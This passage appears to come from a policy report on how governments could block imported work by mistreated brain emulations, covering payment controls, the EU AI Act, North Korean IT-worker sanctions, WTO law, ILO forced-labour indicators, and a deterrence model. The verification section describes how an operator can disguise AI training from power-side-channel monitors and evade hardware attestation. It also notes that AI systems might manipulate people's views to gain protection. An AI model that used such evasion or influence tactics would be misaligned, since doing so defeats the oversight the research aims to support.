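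When a business buys from a foreign seller, the seller usually charges no VAT. The business calculates the tax and reports it on its own return, which an inspector can compare with the business's accounts. Since January 2024, the EU has required payment providers to report anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter, so that it can find sellers who have not registered for VAT.

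A ban on emulated work could use the same intermediaries and payment reports, but sellers would have more reason to evade it than to evade VAT. Admitting a violation would lose them their European customers. Officials enforcing the ban would also have to find out who did the work, whereas tax officials only need to know that a sale took place and what it was worth.

### Network operators, app stores and cloud hosts

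A *network operator* can see which addresses its customers connect to and how much data they exchange, but encryption usually hides the content. Italy has made operators block gambling sites since 2006, and its list has thousands of addresses. Sites get around this by moving to new addresses. Customers can also use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through another computer, so the operator sees only the connection to the VPN.

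The company that runs an *app store* has a record of who submitted each app, reviews what the app does and often takes the payment. In January 2025 Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores because a new law prohibited them from distributing it under Chinese ownership. They restored it about four weeks later, after the government assured them that it would not enforce the law. In the meantime, new users could not download TikTok from the stores, but people who already had it could mostly keep using it. A seller of emulated tutors could also avoid the stores by offering the same lessons on a website.

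A *cloud host* rents out computers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a guide to where lawmakers can regulate AI, explains why hosts are attractive to regulators. Hosts already measure each customer's use for billing, and they can cut a customer off at once. The largest are American companies, so the US government has authority over them even when the customer is abroad. The US has been discussing rules that would make hosts verify the identity of foreign customers since 2021, but has not settled them.

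Curl and Rozenshtein warn that strict rules would push customers toward hosts in other countries. This weakness is serious for emulations, because an owner who has chosen a country for its lax laws can presumably rent or build a data center there. A host's billing records would also show only how much computing a customer bought, not whether the program was an emulation or how its owner treated it.

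### The EU AI Act's reach abroad

A government also needs the legal authority to regulate work done outside its territory. The EU claims this authority in its AI Act, which applies to companies outside the EU that supply or operate an AI system if anyone uses the system's output in the EU.

The Act's preamble describes a case that closely resembles the trade in emulated work, in which a European company hires a contractor abroad to process its data with a high-risk AI system and send back the output. The Act covers the contractor if the contractor intends the output to be used in the EU, even though the system itself never enters the EU. Otherwise European companies could escape the rules by outsourcing. A ban on emulated work could use the same wording to cover a data center abroad that keeps a European bank's accounts.

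The Act is still coming into force in stages:

- Prohibitions on certain uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2, 2025.
- Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025.
- Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring will apply from December 2, 2027.
- Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028.

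The EU postponed the last two dates in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The outsourcing rule matters most for high-risk systems, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

Even with legal authority over a foreign contractor, European officials may be unable to collect a fine from it. The Act requires foreign suppliers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that ignored the Act would presumably not appoint one. Regulators would then have to turn to the contractor's European customer. The Act also protects people affected by an AI system, not the system itself. An emulation might well meet the Act's broad definition of an AI system. If so, its owner could owe duties to the bank's customers but none to the emulation.

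### North Korean IT workers and the presumption about them

North Korea makes money by placing its citizens in remote technology jobs with foreign companies, which do not know whom they have hired. These workers are the closest human parallel to mistreated emulations whose work is sold abroad. The government has assigned thousands of people to such jobs, according to The Record's *US sanctions North Korea IT worker networks in Laos, Vietnam*. It takes an estimated 85 to 90 percent of their earnings, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

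Losing most of one's pay is not in itself forced labor, and outsiders know little about how individual workers are treated. U.S. import law does not require such evidence for goods made by North Koreans. Since 2017 it has presumed that goods made even partly by North Korean citizens are products of forced labor, and CBP must refuse them unless it finds "clear and convincing evidence" that they are not.

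The presumption about North Korean labor applies wherever the workers are, as Ropes & Gray's *Department of Homeland Security Publishes FAQs on North Korean Labor* (2018) explains. In December 2022, CBP began detaining goods from three Chinese companies because its investigation found North Korean labor in their supply chains, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Expands Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts*. By contrast, moving a worker to an unlisted factory outside Xinjiang can defeat the Uyghur Act's presumption.

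A presumption that applied to workers wherever they were would suit emulations, because owners can easily move them. It could cover every copy controlled by an owner from a lax jurisdiction, whichever country's computers it ran on. The North Korean rule can also stop applying to people who escape. An advisory from OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, says that someone who gains South Korean or another citizenship no longer counts as North Korean. An emulation that reached a state willing to protect it would need a similar exemption, or the ban would stop it from earning a living there.

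The presumption covers goods, so it probably would not apply to software that a North Korean programmer sent as a file. The United States deals with that work through sanctions, which do cover services. In March 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned six people and two companies in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain, as it announced in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. One of the six, the head of a Vietnamese company, had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years.

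Americans may not pay anyone on the sanctions list or accept services from them, and can owe a civil penalty even if they did not know whom they were dealing with. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant payment for a listed person can lose its accounts at American banks. This threat gives the United States a degree of influence over payments between other countries that few governments could match.

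### What the sanctions and prosecutions have achieved

American officials estimate that the scheme earned North Korea nearly $800 million in 2024. The U.S. Treasury gives no method for that figure, and it has an interest in showing that the threat is large. Even half that amount would be far more than prosecutors have traced.

In October 2026 the Justice Department announced two arrests in a case involving more than 70 American companies. Prosecutors say the scheme ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and sent roughly $3 million to accounts controlled by North Korea, less than half a percent of the estimate for 2024 alone. In September, FBI agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* cites researchers who expect the disruption to be short-lived.

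In April 2026 two men from New Jersey were sentenced to nine and nearly eight years in prison for helping a North Korean IT-worker scheme that had earned $5 million. The State Department offers rewards of up to $5 million for information, according to The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026). Other countries have also acted, including Australia, which sanctioned two companies in October for employing North Koreans who had hidden their nationality, according to Information Age's *Fake IT workers*. Australia's foreign minister said the practice violated United Nations resolutions against North Korea's export of labor.

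Officials justify the campaign by the weapons that the money pays for and the companies that the workers deceive. It was not designed to help the workers. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that several North Koreans are among those charged in the October case. Even if the campaign cut off all of North Korea's income from this work, the workers would still be under the control of the government that sent them.

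### How false identities defeat the buyers' checks

An employer normally checks a remote worker's documents, talks to the person on video, ships a laptop to a home address and pays into a bank account. North Korean workers get through these checks with help from people who live in the United States. The worker usually uses a stolen identity. A paid helper may appear on camera or receive the laptop, which stays in the helper's home while the worker operates it from abroad. The pay goes to an American account before being sent on.

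Each check therefore points to an American. The security company CrowdStrike, which assisted the FBI, wrote in a blog post quoted by Help Net Security that laptop farms solve problems the workers "cannot easily overcome from abroad". Network monitoring also fails, because the connection to the employer does come from a house in Texas.

An emulation's owner could use the same methods, and some would be easier for an emulation than for a human worker. It remembers a human life, so it could talk convincingly about its education and earlier jobs, and software could give it a face for the video call. But every job obtained this way requires a separate identity, a laptop and often a paid helper who might be caught, so an owner would struggle to place a million copies. Selling their work in bulk through a company would be much cheaper, but would also give regulators a seller to investigate.

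### Would trade rules allow a ban?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to limit barriers to one another's exports, under the GATT for goods and the GATS for services. Digital work such as bookkeeping would probably fall under the GATS, which requires a country to give foreign sellers market access only in the sectors it has listed. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) notes that many developing countries have promised relatively little access for services supplied across borders. A country that had listed bookkeeping would need an exception to keep out emulated bookkeepers.

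The exception that seems most relevant, for prison labor, is in the GATT, which covers goods rather than services. It allows measures concerning "the products of prison labour", a phrase that the Congressional Research Service quotes in its account of US law. When governments negotiated the GATT in 1947, domestic producers often complained about cheap imports made by prisoners. Governments wrote the GATS, which covers services, almost fifty years later and did not include an equivalent exception. Even for goods, it is unclear whether the GATT exception covers forced labor outside prisons.

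Both agreements have an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, and the leading case on services is about American gambling laws. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with many online betting companies, complained in 2003 that the United States was shutting them out. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services, apparently without meaning to, and that its laws broke that promise. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order. The United States still lost because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, so it had not shown that it applied its gambling laws equally to foreign and domestic companies.

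Antigua gained little from winning. The United States kept its laws. Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 an arbitrator allowed $21 million.

A later case is even more relevant to emulations. The EU had banned seal products because Europeans objected to the way hunters killed the animals, and Canada and Norway challenged the ban. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that concern for the welfare of animals abroad could be a matter of public morals. A country could presumably make the same argument about emulations without having to prove that they are legal persons. The Appellate Body still ruled against the EU because the ban's exception for Inuit hunters favored Greenland over Canada in practice, and the EU then amended the ban.

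In both cases the moral aim was acceptable, but the government had applied its rules unevenly. A country that blocked imports of work by mistreated emulations would therefore have to ban the same mistreatment at home. A presumption that all work from a lax jurisdiction comes from mistreated emulations would be harder to defend if well-treated emulations there had no realistic way to rebut it.

Even if a lax jurisdiction won a WTO ruling, it might not be able to enforce it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because members cannot agree on new judges. A country that loses in the first round can appeal "into the void" and leave the case unresolved. A WTO official counted 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), although many countries choose not to use this tactic.

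### The end of the moratorium on digital duties

A government might prefer to tax emulated work rather than ban it. In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium. It expired in March 2026, when ministers could not agree to extend it again.

The United States wanted to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted the usual two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames those two countries for blocking a deal that 164 members supported. Türkiye has since said it would not block a temporary extension, but the moratorium remained lapsed in October, when the WTO's General Council met without reaching a decision (McLoone, 2026). It also lapsed after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members later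 revived it both times.

The expiry has a limited effect. The moratorium covered only duties, so it never prevented a country from banning a digital service. Jose adds that it was a political promise that members could not enforce through WTO disputes, and that the main obstacle to charging duties was practical. Officials would have to decide what the product was, what it was worth, where it came from and when it had entered the country. Members never agreed whether an electronic transmission is a good or a service. Indonesia, the only member to create a tariff category for digital goods, set the rate at zero.

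Many governments have also renewed the promise among themselves. In March, 67 members announced interim arrangements for an agreement that permanently bans such duties between the parties, and 23 members made a separate commitment that took effect in May. India stayed out of the larger agreement but has its own reason to avoid a tariff war. It exported $328 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, according to Business Standard's *India should avoid digital tariffs despite WTO moratorium lapse*.

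A duty would also have to be very high to protect emulations. If a rest requirement tripled the cost of an hour's work, as Hanson's figures imply, a country would need a 200 percent duty to make work done without rest equally expensive. A buyer who paid the duty could still lawfully use the work of an emulation whose owner had tortured it.

### Which control points would work best for emulations?

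The table ranks the control points from 1 (most useful) to 5 for each kind of buyer. The ranking is a judgment based on the records above, since nobody has tried to block work done by emulated minds.

| Control point | What it can see | How a seller gets around it | Large business buyers | Individual buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Contracts, invoices and the supplier's answers | False identities and resellers | 1 | 5 |
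| Payments | The recipient, the amount and the stated type of business | False descriptions, new companies and cryptocurrency | 2 | 1 |
| Cloud hosts | Who rents computers and how much they use | A data center beyond the law's reach | 3 | 3 |
| Network operators | Addresses and the amount of data | VPNs and new addresses | 4 | 4 |
| App stores | The developer and what the app does | A website | 5 | 2 |

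The law could require large businesses to find out who did the work they buy and on whose computers, and penalize them for failing to ask. A bank that buys bookkeeping for millions of customers needs a supplier it can hold to a contract, and the bank's own staff might report a suspicious one. Employers in the North Korean cases made checks and still hired the wrong people, but those were mostly individual hires. A supplier handling all of a bank's accounts would find it harder to hide how it did so much work.

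The supplier could still claim that ordinary AI software had done the work. The buyer would see the same finished accounts either way, so it would need evidence of which program had run. A local firm could also buy emulated work and resell it as its own. The bank's records would then name only the local firm, and the regulator would have to trace the payments to find the data center.

Households could not investigate a supplier, and a government that prosecuted people for hiring an emulated tutor would probably lose public support. To block sales to individuals, a state would do best to start with payments, because a seller can do without an app but still needs to be paid. It could block app store listings next, because two companies run the main stores and many customers never look elsewhere. Neither measure would stop a determined customer. A ban would probably keep emulated tutors out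 of ordinary advertising and app stores, while some households kept paying for them in cryptocurrency, as some gamblers do on offshore sites.

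## How could a regulator tell how an emulated worker was treated?

A bank that buys a legal brief over the internet can't tell from the text whether a person, an ordinary AI system or an emulation wrote it. Customs laboratories can sometimes match cotton to the region where it grew, but an emulation that enjoys its job and one whose owner tortures it could write identical briefs. A regulator would need evidence from the computers that ran the emulation, the people who work with those computers, and the emulation itself.

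The regulator would have to find out what kind of program did the work, whether the seller had declared every emulation it ran, and how the seller treated them. Researchers who study how governments could verify agreements on AI have made some progress on identifying and counting programs, but their methods do not show whether a mind is suffering.

### The signs of forced labor

The ILO's 2012 booklet *ILO Indicators of Forced Labour* describes eleven warning signs for inspectors, which CBP also uses. The ILO revised its guidance in 2025 but kept the same eleven, according to Intertek's *The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*. The table lists a possible counterpart for each, though no law has defined any of them for emulations.

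| Indicator | Possible counterpart for an emulation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidation and threats | Threats of deletion, pain or harm to other copies | Close |
| Isolation | The owner controls every message in or out | Close |
| Deception | Lies to the original person before the scan, or to a copy about its situation | Close |
| Debt bondage | The owner makes the emulation work off the cost of its scan, training and hardware | Close |
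| Restriction of movement | The emulation cannot move to other hardware | Partial |
| Abuse of vulnerability | The owner exploits the emulation's dependence on hardware | Partial |
| Physical and sexual violence | The owner causes pain through the emulation's senses or its simulated brain | Partial |
| Withholding of wages | The owner keeps promised pay or hardware time | Partial |
| Excessive overtime | Long runs without rest | Partial |
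| Abusive working and living conditions | An unpleasant virtual environment | Weak |
| Retention of identity documents | The owner keeps the digital keys that prove who the emulation is | Weak |

Threats are the sign of forced labor that applies best to emulated workers. The ILO tells inspectors to judge a threat from the worker's point of view, which matters here because people disagree about how bad deletion is. A threat of deletion may terrify one emulation but barely trouble another that regards the end of one copy as a lost afternoon.

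Debt carries over too, but copying can multiply it. If an owner spends $1 million scanning and training one person and then makes a million copies, each copy may believe it owes the full $1 million. The owner could then claim $1 trillion in total for a single expense.

Withheld pay is a weaker sign of mistreatment. The ILO's example is a boy in Niger who worked for sixteen months, asked for his wages and was beaten. But an emulated copy that ends after eight hours may never reach payday, and its pay might properly go to the original person or to another copy.

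Almost every emulation would show signs of confinement, because it would run on hardware that somebody else owns. The ILO does not treat dependence on an employer as forced labor unless the employer takes advantage of it. An inspector would therefore need to know whether an emulation could move to another host if it asked to.

The list has no entry for copying a mind without its consent, editing it, or deleting it for refusing work. A regulator would have to add its own indicators, such as deletions soon after a refusal or hours missing from the record of when an emulation ran.

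The ILO and the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), in *Combating forced labour* (2025), recommend that companies follow up possible signs of forced labour by checking documents, visiting the site and interviewing workers, then comparing the results. In their view, nobody can fully judge whether work is involuntary or coerced without hearing from the workers or their representatives.

### What an inspector could find in a data center

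A factory inspector can see signs of mistreatment such as locked exits, bruises and exhausted workers. Inside a data center, an inspector would see only racks of machines. Locked doors and guards would not be evidence of mistreatment, because data centers have them regardless of what they run. Visits would be useful mainly for counting the chips and attaching measuring devices.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The data recorders don't help if the owner encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. Power sensors don't have that problem, and researchers have now shown that they can work on a single chip.

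Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia processor and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software used only the power signal to identify whether the chip was training an AI model, using one to produce answers, or doing something else. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were new to it.

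The researchers then posed as a dishonest operator who disguises training as ordinary use. The disguise that proved hardest to detect was mixing small training updates into a stream of answers. Software that had learned only from other disguises caught this one 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the brief drop in power during an update raised the rate to at least 98 percent. The four disguises they tried slowed the operator's training by 28 to 69 percent.

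The probe can identify the class of work a computer is doing but not the content of that work. To recognize an emulation, researchers would first need recordings of one. Even then, an emulation keeping accounts and one pleading with its owner would both be running the same simulation of neurons, so their power use might look similar. The method could help find undeclared emulations but probably couldn't show which ones were being mistreated.

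Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest a way to inspect what computers are running without exposing clients' secrets. A digital mind with full access to the computers would look for crimes, report whether it had found any, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its code could be public, so both the owner and the regulator could check it. Such an inspector could observe torture directly. But nobody has built one, and it would have to run on hardware that both sides trusted.

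### Matching computing power to declared workers

In one ILO example, an employer on a Brazilian ranch hid workers in holes behind bushes until the labor inspectors left. Inspectors can catch this by comparing the employer's list of workers with the people they find and with the number the work would require. The equivalent for a data center is compute accounting, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as adding up the declared and verified uses of the chips and comparing the total with what the chips could have done.

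Suppose each emulation needs 100 chips, and an owner with 12,000 chips declares 80 emulations. Those should occupy 8,000 chips. If power readings show that all 12,000 are busy, the other 4,000 could be running 40 undeclared emulations.

The owner may have an innocent explanation. Programs often repeat calculations to save memory, and in one example from the same source, this raises actual computing to 1.5 times the declared amount. If emulations did this too, the 80 declared ones would account for all 12,000 chips. But an owner could falsely claim that they repeat calculations, and use the extra chips to run 40 people in secret.

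Baker and colleagues think measuring chips from outside suits cases where a small undeclared fraction is not a major concern. That may be acceptable for an agreement on training large AI models, but in this example a 1 percent error is 120 chips, enough to run one captive emulation around the clock. The researchers also limited their study to operations with thousands of chips running for months, so a stolen copy in somebody's basement would escape attention.

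Verifiers of AI agreements could check an owner's declarations by rerunning random parts of the work to see whether they get the same result. Doing this with emulations would be cruel. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, so an auditor who happened to rerun an hour in which the owner had tortured an emulation would be torturing it again.

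### Certificates from the hardware

Workload attestation would let the chips themselves provide evidence of what they ran. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the data center's owner can't read or change.
2. When a program starts, the chip calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key. In a fuller version, it also signs a record of what went into the program and what came out.
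4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the seller declared.

A bank could require a certificate with every brief. If a supplier claimed that ordinary AI had written a brief, the certificate could confirm that a known language model had produced the text. The regulator would also have to check the model's inputs, because the supplier could have an emulation write the brief and then have the model repeat it.

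*Who Governs the Machine?*, a 2026 paper on the identities of AI agents, argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it. For emulations, certifying the software around the mind would be more useful. A regulator could approve a system that lets every emulation stop work, contact the regulator privately and see a record of any edits to its mind. The certificate would show that the owner had not switched these protections off, though an emulation might still not feel safe enough to use them.

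Parts of this technology exist. Baker and colleagues report that developers have released a limited version of workload certificates, and that the UK AI Security Institute has tested confidential evaluations of AI models with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that systems for protecting and certifying work on AI chips do not yet support workloads spread over several chips. The Shenzhen simulation with as many neurons as a human brain required a supercomputer, so an emulation would almost certainly need more than one chip.

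The security is also poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of this technology. Baker and colleagues expect that determined operators could get around verification devices, whether inside or outside the chips, until much more research is done.

The same hardware can hide abuse as well as reveal it. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link this requires slows a small language model by less than 7 percent and a larger one hardly at all, so an owner could keep inspectors out with little loss of speed. But a buyer could still insist on a certificate before paying, and a seller that refused to provide one would lose the customer.

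### Interviews with randomly chosen copies

The regulator could choose an emulation at random from the computing records, without warning the owner, and move it to a computer the regulator controlled. An interviewer would explain where it was, promise confidentiality, and ask about threats, rest and what happened to colleagues who refused work. The ILO and IOE recommend that human workers be interviewed in a private, neutral place by someone with no ties to the company.

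If an owner mistreats 1 percent of its emulations and every victim would speak up, a regulator that interviews 300 emulations at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one victim. If only a tenth of the victims would speak up, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the regulator would need about 3,000 interviews to bring it back to 95 percent. Interviews would not reveal the mistreatment if no victim would speak up.

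An owner could make emulations afraid to speak by putting copies in a convincing imitation of the regulator's office and punishing those who complain. Unlike human workers, who can at least be fairly sure when they have left the factory, an emulation that remembered this, or had heard about it, couldn't tell a real inspector from another test.

Some of the usual ways to detect coaching would also fail. The ILO and IOE regard identical answers from workers as a sign of coaching. But recent copies of one person might well give identical answers honestly, so the interviewer would have to compare emulations of different people.

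The owner could also swap in a well-treated copy. To prevent this, the regulator would need a continuous record showing that the emulation it interviews is the one that wrote last week's briefs. Each saved state would have a fingerprint, and each period of work would have to begin from the state in which the previous one ended. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses similar guarantees for AI models, meant to keep a model's history continuous and stop operators from copying it secretly. The regulator couldn't know how the emulation was treated during any gap in its record.

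*Editing* is harder to deal with because an owner might remove the memory of abuse or change the emulation until it wanted the job. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind judge later changes to it. The regulator could keep a copy of each person from just after the scan, show it how its later copies live and ask whether it approves. The ILO and IOE suggest asking workers whether they would have taken the job if they had known the conditions. The saved copy could answer that question too, and the job would not have changed its views.

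This test would not help if the owner had chosen an unusually obedient person to copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such a person's copies could become a huge exploited class even though they all consent. The saved emulation is also a person, and the regulator would have to decide what happens to it after it answers. The same applies to any emulation the regulator removes for an interview. Sending it back exposes it to reprisals, and many emulations fear being deleted. A regulator that planned 3,000 interviews might have to pay to keep 3,000 emulations running.

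### Minds that only look content

In *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, Saad uses the term *ethical treatment washing* for a company's efforts to look as if it treats digital minds well, by whatever means are most profitable. A company might change its user interface so that its digital minds seem happy, without making them any happier. An owner who supplied emulated tutors could add a smile to every face and remove complaints from every message, so that parents would see a cheerful tutor regardless of how it felt.

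This is one reason to interview emulations on the regulator's own computers, where the seller's software can't alter what they say. Such interviews would not help if the owner had edited the mind itself. An emulation edited to hide its misery would still be a victim of washing. If the edit had really made it happy, it might not be suffering at all, and the objection would be that it never agreed to the change.

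An emulated worker's output might show signs of mistreatment. *Vulnerable digital minds* (Ziesche, 2025) proposes watching for falling performance, unexplained errors, inconsistent decisions and changes in how a digital mind communicates. A bank could notice some of these without entering the data center. But software faults can cause the same symptoms, and an emulation that expects punishment for mistakes may do excellent work.

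A regulator can't believe every complaint either. Saad points out that AI systems might try to gain protection by influencing whether people regard them as digital minds. An emulation in a lax jurisdiction would have a similar reason to exaggerate if a complaint could get it moved somewhere safer. Interviewers would have to check its story against records of what the computers had run.

### Reports from insiders

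Employees can report abuse without any new technology, and CBP already relies on evidence from workers and campaigners. Baker and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. Staff could also see, in confidence, what their employer had told the regulator, so they would recognize a false declaration.

How well insider reporting works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An emulation business could have very few human staff, and the owner could fill the remaining jobs with copies of one devoted employee. The owner might also keep those copies from contacting anyone outside. Reports would probably be most useful in large companies that still needed many human engineers.

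In a lax jurisdiction, an insider who reveals how emulated workers are mistreated may be breaking local law, even if the mistreatment is legal there. A jurisdiction that bans imports produced this way could offer human insiders a visa as well as a reward, and could offer an emulated insider a computer to run on.

### Presuming mistreatment in data centers that nobody has inspected

Inspections, certificates and interviews all need the owner's cooperation, which the worst owners would be the least likely to give. A law could deal with this by presuming that work from an uninspected data center comes from mistreated emulations. The regulator would then only have to show where the work came from, as CBP does with goods from Xinjiang.

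Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a violation. Refusal is weaker evidence when it comes from the owner of a data center, who, unlike a state that has signed a treaty, may never have agreed to inspections. He might refuse to protect his clients' secrets or because his government forbids him to admit foreigners. A legislature could make inspection a condition of sale, as many countries do for foreign slaughterhouses that export meat to them, and could then block sales by owners who refuse without accusing them of mistreating workers.

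Companies that use no emulations would also have to prove it, because a regulator can't tell from a finished legal brief who wrote it. An AI company could provide certificates showing that a known language model did the work, and a firm of human lawyers could show that it employed enough lawyers to do it. Both would have to spend time or money because of abuse they had no part in.

The cost of inspections would fall most heavily on small owners. Suppose an inspection costs $2 million a year whatever the size of the data center. An owner with 100,000 emulations would pay $20 for each, while an owner with 50 would pay $40,000 for each. If competition keeps prices close to the cost of hardware, the small owner could not recover that money from customers and might have to leave the market, even if he treated his emulations better than the large owner did.

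An owner could avoid much of the expense of inspection by renting space in a data center that inspectors already cover. Because emulations are easy to move, this would also help an honest owner whose government keeps inspectors out. Governments could also subsidize inspections. Saad expects that companies may want shared systems for monitoring the welfare of digital minds but each hope another will pay for them, and he suggests subsidies as one solution.

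The regulator should choose the inspectors and charge owners a fee. If owners could hire their own, the presumption would create a large market for audits as lenient as the one that gave the glove maker Top Glove an "A".

The regulator would also need ways to respond to incomplete evidence that are less severe than barring the seller. Baker and colleagues list requests for clarification, closer investigation and partial penalties. They also list temporarily pausing the computers, but that would suspend the emulations the regulator was trying to protect.

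With 2026 technology, no seller could prove that it treated its emulations well, so the presumption would amount to a complete ban. That might be acceptable before any emulations exist. Saad suggests that early governance could focus on preventing the creation of digital minds, and a complete ban would remove much of the commercial reason to create emulations. If well-treated emulations were already earning their living, the ban would take away the income that pays for their hardware.

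## Would a ban by some jurisdictions protect emulations in the others?

A ban by some countries could protect some of the emulations in others. The number protected would depend mainly on how much of a seller's work goes to the countries with the ban and how much money the seller saves through mistreatment. Countries that bought most of a company's work might get it to stop threatening its emulations, because threats probably save it little. They would find it much harder to stop the company from ending each copy after its shift, because that practice might cut its costs by two-thirds.

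### A model of one seller

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A company in a lax jurisdiction sells work done by emulations at one price everywhere. Its choices depend on four quantities:

- *c* is what the company saves by mistreating an emulation, as a share of the price of its work.
- *x* is the share of the price the company loses when a banning market refuses the work and it has to resell it elsewhere.
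- *s* is the share of its sales that go to banning markets.
- *d* is the chance that a banning market detects the mistreatment.

Let *c* be 0.05, *x* 0.2 and *d* 0.5. On work priced at $100, mistreatment saves $5, refused work still sells for $80 elsewhere, and regulators catch half of the abuse.

Suppose the ban applies to shipments, which here can be files. If the company mistreats an emulation that works for a banning market, it saves $5 but expects to lose half of $20, or $10, so it will treat that emulation well. In general, it will treat the emulations that serve banning markets well when *d·x* is greater than *c*. But it risks nothing by mistreating the emulations that serve other customers, so the ban protects only the share *s*. Solar manufacturers split their production in this way so that they could keep selling to the United States.

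Now suppose the ban applies to the whole company. If regulators find that the company mistreats any of its emulations, it can't sell anything in the banning markets. Mistreatment still saves it 5 percent of its total sales, but puts all its business in those markets at risk. The company reforms completely if *s·d·x* is greater than *c*, and otherwise not at all. With $100 of sales and *s* at 0.3, its expected loss is $3, which is less than the $5 it saves, so it doesn't reform. With *s* at 0.6, the expected loss is $6, so it does.

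| Share of sales in banning markets | Ban on shipments | Ban on the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Protects 30% of the emulations | Protects none |
| 60% | Protects 60% | Protects all |

With these numbers, the company-wide ban works only if the banning markets buy more than half of the company's output. Below that point, a ban on shipments protects more emulations. The 60 percent result also depends heavily on the chance of detection. A company-wide ban requires regulators to find abuse on lines that serve other countries, where they probably have less access. If their chance of detecting it were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the expected loss would fall to $4.80 and the company would reform nothing.

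The owner could also put the clean line into a separate company. When the banning markets buy 60 percent, this costs $3 instead of the $5 that full reform would cost, so the owner will do it unless the law treats both companies as one. The split leaves only 60 percent of the emulations protected instead of all of them. When the banning markets buy only 30 percent, the split costs $1.50, which is less than the $3 the owner could expect to lose by mistreating everyone, so 30 percent of the emulations gain protection instead of none. A country acting alone might therefore do well to allow separate companies, while a large group of countries might do well to forbid them.

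The loss on resale, *x*, is hard to guess for digital work. A legal brief written for one client is worthless to anyone else, so the seller could lose nearly the full price. But a company that loses a market can usually offer the same hardware hours to new clients at a modest discount. The discount would also depend on how many countries joined the ban. If countries that bought 60 percent of the work refused it, sellers would compete for the remaining 40 percent of the market and prices there would drop. If that raised *x* from 0.2 to 0.4, the company's expected loss would double to $12. A group of buyers' influence could therefore grow faster than its market share.

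The model holds *s* fixed. Lax economies may outgrow the banning markets, and *s* would then shrink.

### When mistreatment saves two-thirds of the cost

Using threats or isolation might realistically save 5 percent, since decent virtual surroundings cost little in Hanson's account. Rest costs far more. He estimates that a copy that ends after its eight-hour shift costs a third as much per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen hours.

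Suppose the law counts ending the copy as mistreatment, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. Protected work then sells at 1 and unprotected work at 1/3, so mistreatment saves two-thirds of the protected price. Refusing the work would not be enough to deter this, because at a 50 percent detection rate, a seller that lost the full price of everything it was caught selling would still expect to lose only half the price.

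The state would need a fine as well. A seller that passes off unprotected work as protected makes a profit of 2/3 if nobody notices. If regulators catch it, it can resell the work elsewhere at 1/3, which covers its costs, and pay the fine. Cheating therefore pays unless

*fine > (1 − d)/d × 2/3*

where the fine is a multiple of the price of protected work.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter cheating |
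|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 times the price |
| 25% | 2 times |
| 10% | 6 times |
| 5% | 12.7 times |

CBP can charge an importer three times the value of goods the importer fails to return. A fine of that size would deter this kind of cheating only if regulators caught more than about 18 percent of it. They would also have to collect the money, which could be difficult because a foreign data center may own nothing in the banning country.

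The saving could be even larger than Hanson's estimate. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes storing an emulation's state at its most productive moment, starting a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterward. He thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Most emulations in Hanson's *The Age of Em* are temporary copies of this kind, so a ban that counted ending them as mistreatment would apply to most of the workforce.

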